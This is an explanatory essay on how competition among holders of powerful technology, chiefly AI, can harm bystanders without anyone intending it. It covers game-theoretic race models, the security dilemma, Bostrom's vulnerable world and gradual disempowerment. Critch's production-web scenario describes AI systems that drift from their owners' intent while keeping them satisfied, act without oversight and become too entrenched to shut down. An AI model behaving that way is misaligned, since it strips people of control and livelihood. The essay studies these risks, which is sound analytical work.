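# How powerful technology can concentrate power and cause harm that nobody intends

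## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Some technologies make the people who have them far more capable than the people who lack them. Nuclear weapons did this for a handful of states, and many researchers expect artificial intelligence (AI) to do it for whoever controls the strongest systems. People commonly fear that a tyrant or terrorist group will misuse such technology. A less familiar fear is that rivals who wish nobody ill may push one another into uses that none of them would have chosen alone, and that people outside the rivalry may lose land, income or political influence as a result. In this argument, a *holder* is a person, firm or state that has the technology and can use it, and a *bystander* lacks the technology but is affected by its use.

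Writers on the subject often call such technology "god-like", a phrase that comes from the biologist Edward O. Wilson. He had used it by 9 September 2009, in a public conversation with James Watson at Harvard's Sanders Theatre (announced in the Harvard Museum of Natural History's *Looking Back, Looking Forward*, 2009). When the moderator asked whether humanity would solve the crises of the next hundred years, Wilson said it would, given honesty and intelligence. But according to Harvard Magazine's *James Watson and Edward O. Wilson*, he then described the underlying problem as "paleolithic emotions; medieval institutions; and god-like technology". He reworked the line for his 2012 book *The Social Conquest of Earth*, and *Star Wars civilization* (Milan, 2013) quotes the passage.

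Wilson treated humanity as a single "we". The argument below divides that "we" into holders and bystanders. It keeps his complaint about institutions but doesn't depend on paleolithic emotions, since calm and well-informed holders would face the same pressures.

### The premises

1. Some actors, the holders, gain capability far beyond that of bystanders.
2. Holders compete with one another for wealth, security or influence.
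3. Some uses of the technology bring the user an advantage while putting costs on bystanders, or a shared risk on everyone.
4. A holder who declines such a use loses influence to rivals who do not.
5. Nothing binding, whether a law, a treaty or a stronger power, stops those rivals.
6. Those who lose cannot easily recover what they lost.

If all six premises are true, holders will probably adopt harmful uses, and the harm will probably last, regardless of how the holders feel about the people harmed. The conclusion is only probable because premise 4 describes a loss that a holder may choose to accept.

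Premises 1 and 6 determine how large the harm is and how long it lasts. If bystanders could match the technology, they would not depend on anyone's restraint, and if they could reverse their loss the next year, it would be ordinary politics. The claim that no one need intend harm rests on premises 2 to 5. Under premise 3, a holder has a reason to use the technology other than the harm itself. Under premises 2 and 4, that reason becomes competitive pressure, meaning the loss of wealth, security or influence that an actor expects if it declines an advantage its rivals take. Premise 5 rules out the usual remedy. Without premise 4, the argument would be about greed or carelessness, because a holder could decline the advantage without losing anything.

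People who accept the other premises also tend to disagree about premise 4 in particular cases. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the fear of being the only one to hold back drives rivalry between states more than anything else, and that a state able to survive being cheated can wait to see what others do. His example is the American quarrel over whether to rush the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead. Its advocates thought that if the Soviets got there first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". Both sides recognised the rivalry but disagreed about how much harm losing one round of it would do.

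### Two holders and the people outside

A small example shows how the premises work together. Two holders of the technology, A and B, each choose to restrain themselves or to use it. Higher scores are better, and each use lowers the bystanders' score by 5.

| | B restrains | B uses |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | A 3, B 3, bystanders 0 | A 1, B 4, bystanders −5 |
| **A uses** | A 4, B 1, bystanders −5 | A 2, B 2, bystanders −10 |

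If B restrains, A gets 4 by using and 3 by restraining. If B uses, A gets 2 by using and 1 by restraining. Using is better for A either way, and B faces the same payoffs, so both use. Each gets 2, though each would have got 3 if both had restrained. Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma, and Jervis notes that defecting is the only rational move if the game is played once. Formal models of technology races extend this game by letting racers choose how much safety to give up.

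The bystanders' loss doesn't affect either holder's choice, because it isn't part of either holder's payoff. Both would still use the technology if the loss were 500 instead of 5. The total for everyone, bystanders included, falls from 6 if both holders refrain to −6 if both use the technology. In the second case the bystanders lose 10, though no one wanted them to.

Premise 5 matters a great deal here, because an authority that fined each use anything more than 1 would make restraint the better choice in every case. The fine would need to be only a little over a fifth of the harm it prevents. Repetition can also favor restraint, even without an authority. Suppose each holder restrains until the other breaks the truce, and then uses the technology in every later round. Breaking the truce earns 4 once and 2 in each round after that, while keeping it earns 3 every round. If *p* is the chance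 that another round follows, keeping the truce is at least as good as breaking it when 3/(1 − *p*) is at least 4 + 2*p*/(1 − *p*), which means *p* must be at least one half. But this calculation assumes that the cheated holder is still around to retaliate. If one lost round is enough to finish a holder, the threat of retaliation won't deter the other from breaking the truce.

In this table, the holders would welcome an enforceable agreement to restrain themselves, and it would also protect the bystanders. That result depends on the particular payoffs. If joint use paid each holder 4 instead of 2, perhaps because they had learned not to interfere with each other, both would willingly use the technology. Any pact between them would serve to maintain joint use, and the bystanders would still lose 10. If joint use still paid 2 each, but a lone user earned 7 while the other holder got 1, the holders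 would do best to take turns, averaging 4 each. The bystanders would then lose 5 every round, even if both holders fully kept their agreement. Whether an agreement between the holders helps anyone else therefore depends on what they agree to do.

Jervis found a real ranking of this kind in a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its author reasoned that if only Britain built a line to Seistan, Britain would gain; if only Russia built one, Britain would be much worse off; and if both built, each would spend a good deal of money and end up where it started. He therefore favoured building. Jervis points out that the memorandum left out the possibility that neither side builds, and the passage he quotes also leaves out the people of Seistan.

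Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about AI companies in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They observe that a developer that slows down to invest in safety puts itself at a competitive disadvantage, while the benefit goes to society at large. The 272 experts they surveyed over three rounds in late 2025 rated AI users and people affected by AI as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all of the 24 risks in the study. They rated affected people as only minimally to moderately responsible for addressing most of those risks, and placed most of the responsibility on the developers of general-purpose AI and on governments, regulators and standards bodies.

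### The security dilemma

The holders in the table compete for gain, but states are often driven more by fear, which makes the problem harder. John Herz named this version the security dilemma in 1950. One side's defensive preparations make the other side less safe, so both arm. Jervis contrasts this with life inside a country, where a person can put bars on the windows without alarming the neighbours. Britain between the wars needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and a navy of that size could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies. The British prime minister Ramsay MacDonald assured the Japanese that "Nobody wanted Japan to be insecure." Jervis doesn't dispute that MacDonald was sincere, but the navy could threaten Japan whatever Britain intended.

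The dilemma remains even when governments have good intentions today, because no government can bind its successors. Jervis later wrote in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* (2001) that states can neither ignore the chance that a peaceful neighbour will turn aggressive nor credibly guarantee that they will stay peaceful themselves. This problem may not be limited to governments. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) lists difficulty in making credible commitments among the things that can prevent mutual gains when AI systems deal with one another or with people.

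A state that is content with existing borders may still try to control land or supplies in bystander countries, since no authority guarantees its access to them. Jervis counts this among the reasons for Japan's drive into China and Southeast Asia before the Second World War. He also quotes the British statesman Arthur Balfour complaining that every five years or so he discovered "a new sphere which we have got to guard" in order to protect the approaches to India. Britain saw each addition as defensive, even though it brought another country into the area Britain defended.

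It is much less certain how often real rivalries fit this pattern than that the logic holds. Hostile acts look alike whether they come from fear or from ambition, and Jervis doubted that even the archives would settle the matter for the Cold War, given that historians still cannot agree about 1914. The Cuban missile crisis shows the difficulty. Later scholarship suggested that Nikita Khrushchev wanted missiles in Cuba partly to put pressure on the Western position in Berlin, which was an offensive aim. But defensive motives help explain why Berlin worried him so much, which fits the more familiar reading of the crisis as two frightened powers misreading each other. A claim that no one in a given rivalry intended harm therefore needs evidence about motives, not just evidence of a race.

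### What it means that nobody intends harm

Whether someone intended a harm can depend on whether they wanted it, accepted it as a side effect, or failed to foresee it. A factory owner might dump waste in a river to poison the town downstream. He might dump it because disposal is expensive, knowing that it will poison the town and regretting it. Or he might dump it without knowing that it is poisonous. Jeremy Bentham distinguished the first two cases in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), where he wrote that an intentional consequence may be intended "directly" or "only obliquely". A consequence is obliquely intended when the person expects it but does not act to bring it about.

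The argument from competition rules out only that holders want to cause harm. They may know exactly what their conduct will do to bystanders and go ahead because a rival would otherwise gain. Such harm is unintended in the sense that nobody wants it, but intended in Bentham's sense, which includes harm that is foreseen. Much confusion comes from mixing the two senses. The distinction also matters for remedies, because better forecasting helps holders who did not foresee the harm but not those who foresaw it and felt unable to stop.

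Harms also move from one class to another as knowledge spreads, and for AI much of that movement has already happened. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues estimated the chance of catastrophic harm by 2030, if organisations and governments carry on as they are, at 16.6% from competitive dynamics and 18.0% from the centralisation of power. These figures are averages of personal judgements with wide margins, not measured frequencies, and the survey counted financial losses above 100 billion dollars as catastrophic, a much lower bar than mass death. Even so, they make it hard for a developer in 2026 to claim that nobody had thought of the danger. The panel also expected practical, cost-effective precautions to lower the risk from competitive dynamics to 7%, but the risk from power centralisation only to 11%. On that judgement, reducing competition would leave much of the risk from centralised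 power in place.

### Misuse, accident and structure

Discussions of AI risk long sorted harms into misuse and accidents. Misuse means that a person uses the technology unethically, most clearly when the motive is malicious. An accident means that the system behaves in a way its makers did not intend. The political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, and so to one culprit or one faulty machine. They proposed adding a structural perspective, which looks at how a technology changes the situation people are in and the incentives they face. Structural risk is danger that comes from that situation rather than from one actor's malice or one system's malfunction.

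Zwetsloot and Dafoe identify structural risks by asking whether a change in one person's behaviour would prevent much of the harm. Changing the mind of one malicious person could do so in a case of misuse, and one more careful engineer might do so in the case of an accident. With a structural risk, changing any single agent's behaviour would do little to reduce the danger. They compare it to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than which event set it off. According to one well-known account, Europe's railways helped cause the First World War, even though the trains worked perfectly and nobody misused them, because their interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians still dispute how much the timetables mattered. They are equally tentative about their main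 AI case, in which better surveillance makes hidden nuclear forces easier to find and so tempts even a defensive state to strike first in a crisis.

A risk can meet the test to different degrees, as the two-holder table shows. If only A holds back, bystanders lose 5 instead of 10, so one agent's restraint halves the harm. With twenty holders, one agent's restraint would prevent only a twentieth of the harm, and it would prevent none if the other nineteen took over the business that agent gave up. A risk is structural in the strict sense only when there are many holders or when rivals quickly take over what one of them gives up.

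Later classifications have kept the idea. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside apply the label "environmental/structural" to the AI race, in which competition drives actors to deploy unsafe systems although this is in no one's interest. Their definition is narrower than Zwetsloot and Dafoe's from 2019, which also covers monopolistic markets and the displacement of workers, where somebody plainly does gain. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind list structural risks beside misuse, mistakes and misalignment (a system knowingly acting against its developer's intent), and warn that real cases often mix several of these. They then set structural risks aside, arguing that these often call for new norms or institutions and are much harder for a developer to address. They describe the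 difficulty fairly, but the omission means that a leading developer's technical safety plan does not directly cover the kind of harm at issue here.

A structural explanation can show why a holder was under pressure, but it leaves open whether the holder should have resisted, or should have worked for a rule that relieved the pressure on everyone. Some readers still take it as an excuse. In the discussion beneath *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Rohin Shah remarked that "structural" suggests to him that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. Years before, Jervis had called the security dilemma a "no fault" argument that is politically and psychologically attractive, and that appeal is a reason to use such explanations carefully.

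### Few holders, many holders

People who worry that AI is in too few hands and people who worry that it is spreading too widely can both be right. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to technology to create new pathogens. That number is alarming for anyone trying to prevent a disaster, since a single reckless team can decide the outcome for everybody. But it is only about four people in every million. Far more people can have a capability than any authority could watch, even when almost everyone lacks it.

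A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable AI models of its time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. It can decide who uses those models and on what terms. The developer of an open-weight model gives up most of that control, because anyone can download the model's trained parameters and run them. Open release lets more people hold copies of a model, although the largest models require hardware that most people do not own.

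An increase in the number of holders therefore does not necessarily help everyone else. Diffusion, the spread of a technology to more holders, helps the bystanders who become holders. For those who remain bystanders, it may only add rivals to a competition they have no part in. If the payoffs in the table carried over unchanged to twenty holders, bystanders would lose 100 instead of 10.

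## The view that competition can cause harm nobody wants

### The tribes and their stronger neighbour

A contest can also draw in groups that want to stay out of it. Andrew Bard Schmookler (1984) built a theory of history on this idea in *The Parable of the Tribes*. He imagined several tribes living within reach of one another. They can all have peace if they all choose it. But if one tribe seeks conquest, each of its neighbours meets one of four fates. The aggressor may destroy the neighbour and seize its land, or absorb it and remake it to serve the conqueror. The neighbour may withdraw to somewhere remote and undesirable, leaving its homeland to the empire. Or it may defend itself successfully, but only by adopting whatever organisation or technology made the aggressor strong.

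Each of these outcomes spreads the power-seeking tribe's habits over more territory. Because a single tribe can end peace for all, in Schmookler's words, "no one is free to choose peace". A tribe that flees changes least, but Schmookler thought that flight only postpones the confrontation. The civilised societies of Asia, for example, carried on much as before while competition was producing powerful nation-states in Europe, until those states grew strong enough to reach them. A tribe that imitates the power-seeker gains power of its own, but must now organise its life around a struggle it never wanted. The list does not include an alliance of the peaceful tribes, though Schmookler could answer that an alliance strong enough to stop a conqueror would have to arm and organise like one.

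The parable was Schmookler's answer to a puzzle: if people adopt new ways of living because they prefer them, why has ten thousand years of invention not served human needs better? He accepted that some things, such as antibiotics, fine silks and the idea of liberty, spread by choice. But he argued that a second process works on whole societies much as natural selection works on organisms. A practice survives if it strengthens the society that has it, whether or not anyone likes living that way. He said this process was indifferent to human welfare rather than hostile to it. Social order and decent nutrition make a society stronger, so people in strong societies often get both. He compared these people to a dairy cow, which is fed well until it is worth more as meat.

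One tribe in the parable wants conquest, so the parable doesn't seem to show harm without ill will. But Schmookler gave a less sinister reason for the first attack. Populations tend to grow until something limits them, and a society that stops expanding at its neighbour's border accepts more early deaths among its own people. If no higher authority prevents it, some societies will take their neighbours' land. This reasoning applies much better to farming peoples short of land than to rich countries with low birth rates. However, the theory requires an aggressor only at the start. Once one tribe has armed, the others may arm purely out of fear, as in the security dilemma that Jervis described.

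Schmookler argues for two of the six premises set out earlier: that holders compete (premise 2), and that whoever declines an advantage loses out to those who take it (premise 4). In his account, civilised societies have always dealt with one another without any binding authority (premise 5). His historical evidence is suggestive at best. He points out that civilisations which arose more or less separately in the Old World and the New developed along similar lines, but he concedes that a trend towards greater power doesn't prove that selection for power caused it, since many of the same changes help a society in other ways.

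Schmookler also admitted that conquest often changes the conquered little, as in the wars among Europe's industrial powers and the Soviet domination of Eastern Europe. He expected deep transformation mainly where the victor won because of a large cultural difference that affects power. Premise 1 is a wide gap in capability, so his theory should work best where one side has a technology that the other lacks.

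### From tribes to markets and politics

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes a widely read blog, extended this reasoning from war to ordinary economic and political life. *Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014) takes its title from a Carthaginian demon in a poem by Allen Ginsberg. In a passage reproduced in *Notes From Moloch*, Alexander draws a question from the poem: "If everyone hates the current system, who perpetuates it?" Ginsberg's answer is Moloch. Alexander argues that nobody fits that role, and that naming a demon makes this easier to notice.

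Alexander describes what he calls multipolar traps, in which several parties compete for something, such as profit or votes, and one gets ahead by giving up something else they all value. The others must do the same or drop out. In the end, their relative positions are about the same as before, but they have all lost what they gave up. Fishing crews empty a lake this way, and governments cut taxes to lure business from one another until all of them collect less. Alexander also argues that technology weakens the restraints that prevent such outcomes.

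One reply, *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, objects that Alexander seems to assume people are 100% selfish, and that assuming 95% would change the outcome. The two-holder game from the previous section offers a test. In that game, a holder gained one point more by using the technology than by showing restraint, and bystanders lost five. Suppose "95% selfish" means that a holder counts a twentieth of the bystanders' loss as its own. A loss of five then counts as only 0.25, which is less than the one point gained, so the holder still uses the technology. Restraint becomes the better choice once the loss exceeds 20. A little concern for others would therefore prevent the worst harms in that game but not the smaller ones.

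Alexander has a good answer, because his argument is about who survives as well as what people choose. If restraint drives a holder out of the market, the holders who remain will be the ones who cared less, and holders will become less decent on average over time. How much this matters depends largely on how fast it happens. His many examples support premise 4 but give weaker support to premise 5, since a legislature can often end a trap of this kind with a single law, such as a fishing quota. The most worrying examples are those, like tax competition between countries, where no legislature has authority over all the competitors.

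### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers what could happen if nobody has such authority and inventions keep coming. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom hypothesises that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless it leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. He defines devastation as at least the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output lasting over a decade.

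The semi-anarchic default condition has three features. First, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone opposes. Second, the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially where national security is at stake. Third, people's motives vary. Many actors pursue money, power or comfort, and a few would wreck civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves. The second feature is a more exact form of premise 5.

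Some of the dangers Bostrom lists depend on the few people who want to cause destruction. If anyone could build a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, somebody would. He calls this a type-1 vulnerability. His type-2 vulnerabilities are more relevant here because they involve people with ordinary motives.

In a type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have an incentive to. Bostrom's example is a nuclear rivalry in which striking first is safe. By the mid-1960s both superpowers had forces that could survive an attack and retaliate, especially missiles on submarines, and many strategists credit those forces with making the Cold War more stable. Bostrom asks what would have happened if submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect. The side that struck first would have survived fairly well, or believed it would, and the other would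 have been destroyed. Even with the same weapons and leaders, these changed incentives could have led each government to conclude that it had to attack before its rival reached the same conclusion.

A type-2b vulnerability needs no actor with that kind of power, because it arises when many people each have a reason to do something slightly damaging and the combined damage is ruinous. Bostrom imagines a world in which greenhouse gases warm the planet by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C, fossil fuels are even cheaper and more plentiful, and clean energy is harder to develop. Nobody who drives to work in that world is trying to end civilisation, and one driver who stays at home makes no noticeable difference. Type 2b is therefore structural in the strict sense by Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test. Type 2a is less clear-cut. Two governments avoid the war if both hold back, but one that holds back alone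 may be attacked.

Bostrom also describes how rivalry could lead to an accident. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and further calculations correctly showed that it would not. Twelve years later, American scientists predicted that the Castle Bravo bomb would yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would contribute nothing. Bostrom then supposes that careful work in the 1940s had put the chance of igniting the atmosphere at 1%, and that settling the question would have taken another ten years. The leaders of the Manhattan Project would presumably have wanted everyone to wait, but they might still have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would not wait. Bostrom counts the resulting disaster as type 2a, since failed coordination as well as bad luck would have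 caused it.

Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. His paper shows how one invention could make premises 3 and 4 true in a world where they hadn't been before, but he assumes for the sake of argument that such an invention exists. The submarines also show that technology can make restraint safer. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that the world is becoming more vulnerable and warned against relying too much on governance. The warning deserves weight because Bostrom's general remedy is far stronger policing and global governance, and whoever ran those institutions would hold enormous power.

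A version of type 2a now appears in writing about AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that a race between the United States and China would carry three dangers: losing it, starting a war, and losing control of the AI. Some analysts share Zwetsloot and Dafoe's worry that AI could find hidden nuclear forces, which is close to Bostrom's imagined case. The political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to defeat such efforts. Rendall and colleagues reply that leaders who wrongly feared a first strike might still be quick to attack in a crisis. They also think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If so, premise 2 is only partly true of the two countries so far, and an American sprint might make it fully true.

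### A model of the race

Bostrom had earlier helped build a mathematical model of how competition reduces caution. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. Giving up 0.1 of safety therefore helps a team as much as gaining 0.1 of capability.

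The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each of which knows both capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. Let *s* be the leader's level of safety. The runner-up can stay behind or overtake:

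- If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, so the runner-up expects *s*(1 − *e*).
- To overtake, it must make up the gap by setting its own safety just below *s* − Δ. It then wins and expects almost *s* − Δ.

The runner-up does better by overtaking if *s* − Δ is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as possible without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake, so it chooses *s* = Δ/*e*. If its lead is at least as large as *e*, it can choose complete safety (*s* = 1). Armstrong and colleagues give the same result, including the cap at 1. The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − Δ/*e* whenever the lead is smaller than the enmity.

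| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

With *e* = 0.5, a runner-up that stays behind expects 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2. To overtake, it must cut its safety to just under 0.2, so it expects just under 0.2. It has no reason to overtake, but the leader has already given up more than half of its safety to keep it behind.

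Nobody in this model gains from a disaster. But the row with *e* = 1 is weak evidence about well-meaning rivals, because it assumes that each team considers a competitor's safe success as bad as a catastrophe. Such a team is hard to call well-meaning, unless it expects the competitor to do something dreadful with the technology. The row with *e* = 0.5 is more persuasive. In that case, each team considers a rival's safe success half as good as its own and far better than a disaster, and the chance of disaster is still 60%.

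Enmity also affects whether the teams could agree to stop. Under an enforceable pact of complete safety, the leader would win and expect a payoff of 1, while the runner-up would expect 1 − *e*. With *e* = 0.5, the pact raises the leader's expected payoff from 0.4 to 1 and the runner-up's from 0.2 to 0.5, so both should sign. With *e* = 1, the leader's rises from 0.2 to 1 but the runner-up's stays at 0, so the leader would have to offer the runner-up something more, perhaps a share in the result. Armstrong and colleagues recommend such steps, including joint projects, shared discoveries and agreement on common aims.

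### More teams and more information

To study larger races, Armstrong and colleagues let chance set each team's capability, anywhere between 0 and a maximum *μ* with equal likelihood. A high *μ* means that skill matters a lot and skimping on safety gains little. They compare teams that know nobody's capability, even their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. Putting *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2 into their formulas gives these chances of disaster:

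| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous in every row. When everyone's capability is public, only the runner-up puts pressure on the leader, so a fifth team adds danger only because it tends to narrow the gap between the best two teams. That gap averages a third of *μ* with two teams and a sixth of *μ* with five.

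However, adding teams lowers the risk if teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. With *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 5, the formulas give a 3% chance of disaster for two teams and 1.3% for five. The risk falls because only a weak team takes chances in those conditions, and a weak team seldom beats four others.

Armstrong and colleagues were more surprised to find that information can make the race more dangerous. The race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. It is usually more dangerous when all capabilities are public than when each team knows only its own. An exception is a race between two teams with *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 0.5, where the chance of disaster is 67% if teams know both capabilities and 78% if they know only their own. They therefore suggest more sharing where enmity and the value of skill are both low, and more secrecy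 elsewhere, but note that secrecy makes it harder to build trust.

Advice to keep rivals ignorant about each other looks worse if war is possible. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so two states may each believe they would win a fight. Such ignorance could make governments less careful in a crisis, even though it makes teams more careful in the model. The two arguments are compatible because the only disaster in the model is an unsafe AI.

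The model quantifies premise 4. A team's competitive pressure is what it loses by letting a rival win, *s* × *e*, and the calculation shows how much safety that pressure removes. The model builds in the other premises by assuming that the first AI is decisive, teams cannot make binding promises, and the race happens only once. The paper also assumes that precautions always slow a team down. Where customers or regulators reward a safer system, part of that disadvantage disappears and the race becomes less dangerous than the formulas suggest. Bystanders have no payoff in the model, so a safe win counts as a full success for the winner even if the winner then leaves everyone else poor. The model therefore covers risks that everybody shares, but not harms that fall only on outsiders.

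### The production web

Andrew Critch, a researcher on AI risk, described a way for competition to destroy people without the winner and finish line that a race of this kind needs. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) begins with software that helps managers run their companies. The software proves able to do most of the managing. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so nearly all adopt it, and the most automated ones close deals fastest. These companies begin to trade mainly with one another, in materials, construction, utilities and precise robotic manufacturing. In time they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. Machines replace almost all the human workers, who receive generous retirement packages.

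At this stage people are richer than ever because the web sells them goods at very low prices, which also makes it hard for them to object. The test under the competition law that applies to Critch's companies is whether consumers are worse off, and they plainly are not. The companies stop using human-run banks because those banks are slow, and regulators lose sight of what the companies are doing. Boards of directors can no longer tell whether the companies serve people or only keep them content. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the factories are too well defended and too closely tied to basic needs for anyone to shut them down. The companies then use up resources that people need and machines do not, including farmland, drinking water and finally oxygen.

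Critch retells the story with different actors taking the steps, and every version ends the same way. In one version, engineers automate their work before managers do. In another, banks automate to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract the web, and their economies boom, so stricter countries must follow them or lose significance. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going and that person catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. Persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere may be easier than persuading one member to stay away.

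Critch thinks people could truthfully describe the disaster in two ways. They could say that many agents each played a part and none was the main cause, or that the pressure to produce caused people to lose control and then die out. He wants both the remedy the first description suggests, which is to give every company and AI system a strong aversion to harming people, and the one the second suggests, which is to reduce the pressure itself. He also notes that research on earlier industries has found races to the top and to the middle, so he doesn't treat a race to the bottom as the only possible result of competition.

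Unlike most of Alexander's examples, the version with competing governments explains why premise 5 might stay true even though many governments would like to regulate. Critch also explains how the loss could become permanent (premise 6), since people come to depend on the companies before they see the danger. He mostly assumes that a company that keeps serving people is at a serious disadvantage.

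### Would aligned AI prevent it?

Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, objected to that assumption in the discussion of the post. He argued that the story fails if each company's AI is aligned, meaning that it reliably does what the people controlling it intend. A company with aligned AI could be fully automated, trade in the same network and produce just as efficiently, and it would pass the proceeds to its shareholders. If food or oxygen ran short, it would work hard to secure them because its owners need them. Its automated chief executive could also explain to the board where things were heading. Christiano asked when in the story the companies had stopped aiming to benefit their shareholders, and who had decided that they should.

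Critch replied that the boards gradually give up control themselves. At first, the automated chief executive meets the board regularly to check that it is doing what the directors want. The meetings slow the company down, so the directors tell it to act without consulting them. It warns that its decisions will match their wishes less well, and they tell it to carry on anyway. Every board would like all the boards to stop doing this, but none can arrange it. Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree and argues that competition reduces it with the owners' consent.

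Christiano would not call such a system aligned. He said it is a standard example of the failure that alignment research exists to prevent, because the AI keeps its owner satisfied with each decision while drifting away from what the owner really wants. Part of the disagreement is therefore about what "aligned" means. Both men think the boards end up with systems that don't do what the boards want. Christiano would fix this by making faithful systems cheaper to build, and Critch by making it easier for companies and countries to reach agreements.

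They also disagreed about how much a company loses by continuing to serve people, the loss in premise 4. Christiano thought it was tiny. He imagined an owner who saves 95% of income in a world where the average is 99%, and so spends five times as much of it as others do. He estimated that the owner's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown ten-thousandfold. If wealth simply grows in proportion to saving, the fall is closer to a third. This slow decline is also a reply to Alexander, since selection that weak would take an extremely long time to remove people who care about something besides winning.

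Critch agreed that the long-run cost of supporting people is small, but he thought that ignoring their interests could bring a large advantage early on. He pictured two societies that both want to preserve human values. In one, a group that cares only about growth makes its society more productive, in steps too small to alarm anyone. The other society feels threatened and allows a similar group to flourish. Christiano asked why the growth-minded groups would do so well. An American manufacturer that gave its methods to Chinese competitors would lose money, so he saw no reason to expect producers in rival countries to cooperate better than the countries themselves. Critch suggested that automated firms would negotiate better and could strike deals that benefited both sides. That is possible, but he did not give the worked example his argument needs.

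Carl Shulman, who developed the race model with two others, sided with Christiano. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China together produce about two-fifths of the world's economic output. He argued that these powers are willing to regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons far less serious than extinction. He thought they were few enough to make a deal, and strong enough to enforce it, if their AI advisers honestly told them that everyone was about to die. He accepted that the United States and China might wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, but thought they probably wouldn't. Critch's personal estimate was a 10% or higher chance that a race to the bottom between societies ends in human extinction this century, and a chance of about 3% at most that a single power takes over. He said both estimates had fallen considerably over the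 previous three years.

Christiano and Shulman have a stronger argument than Critch about extinction. Critch's story requires owners and governments to keep accepting a loss that will kill them too, even though they have honest and capable AI advisers. But Christiano's objection relies on people owning shares, and Shulman's relies on governments wanting to survive. An aligned company that pays its shareholders faithfully owes nothing to a person who has no shares and whose work it no longer needs. That person could lose income and influence even if every AI did exactly what its owner intended, and the owners would have far less reason to prevent this because they would lose nothing themselves.

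## The view that people lose power once they are no longer needed

Most people have some influence because others need them. Employers need their work, and governments need their taxes, their military service and at least their grudging consent. This bargaining power doesn't depend on anyone's kindness. If AI came to do nearly all work better and more cheaply than humans, most people could lose it.

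In January 2025, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues turned this worry into a general argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. A version titled *Position* followed at a machine-learning conference that July. Gradual disempowerment is their term for the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation. They contrast it with the sudden takeover by a hostile AI that safety researchers more often discuss.

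### Six claims about institutions

The argument has six steps:

1. The economy, culture and the state broadly serve people at present, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep them that way partly through explicit acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly through implicit control, because these systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. As AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of control weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
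4. Where these systems already reward things that are bad for people, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one makes the others worse.
6. If they all drift far enough, people will be unable to command resources or influence events, and may not even be able to keep themselves alive.

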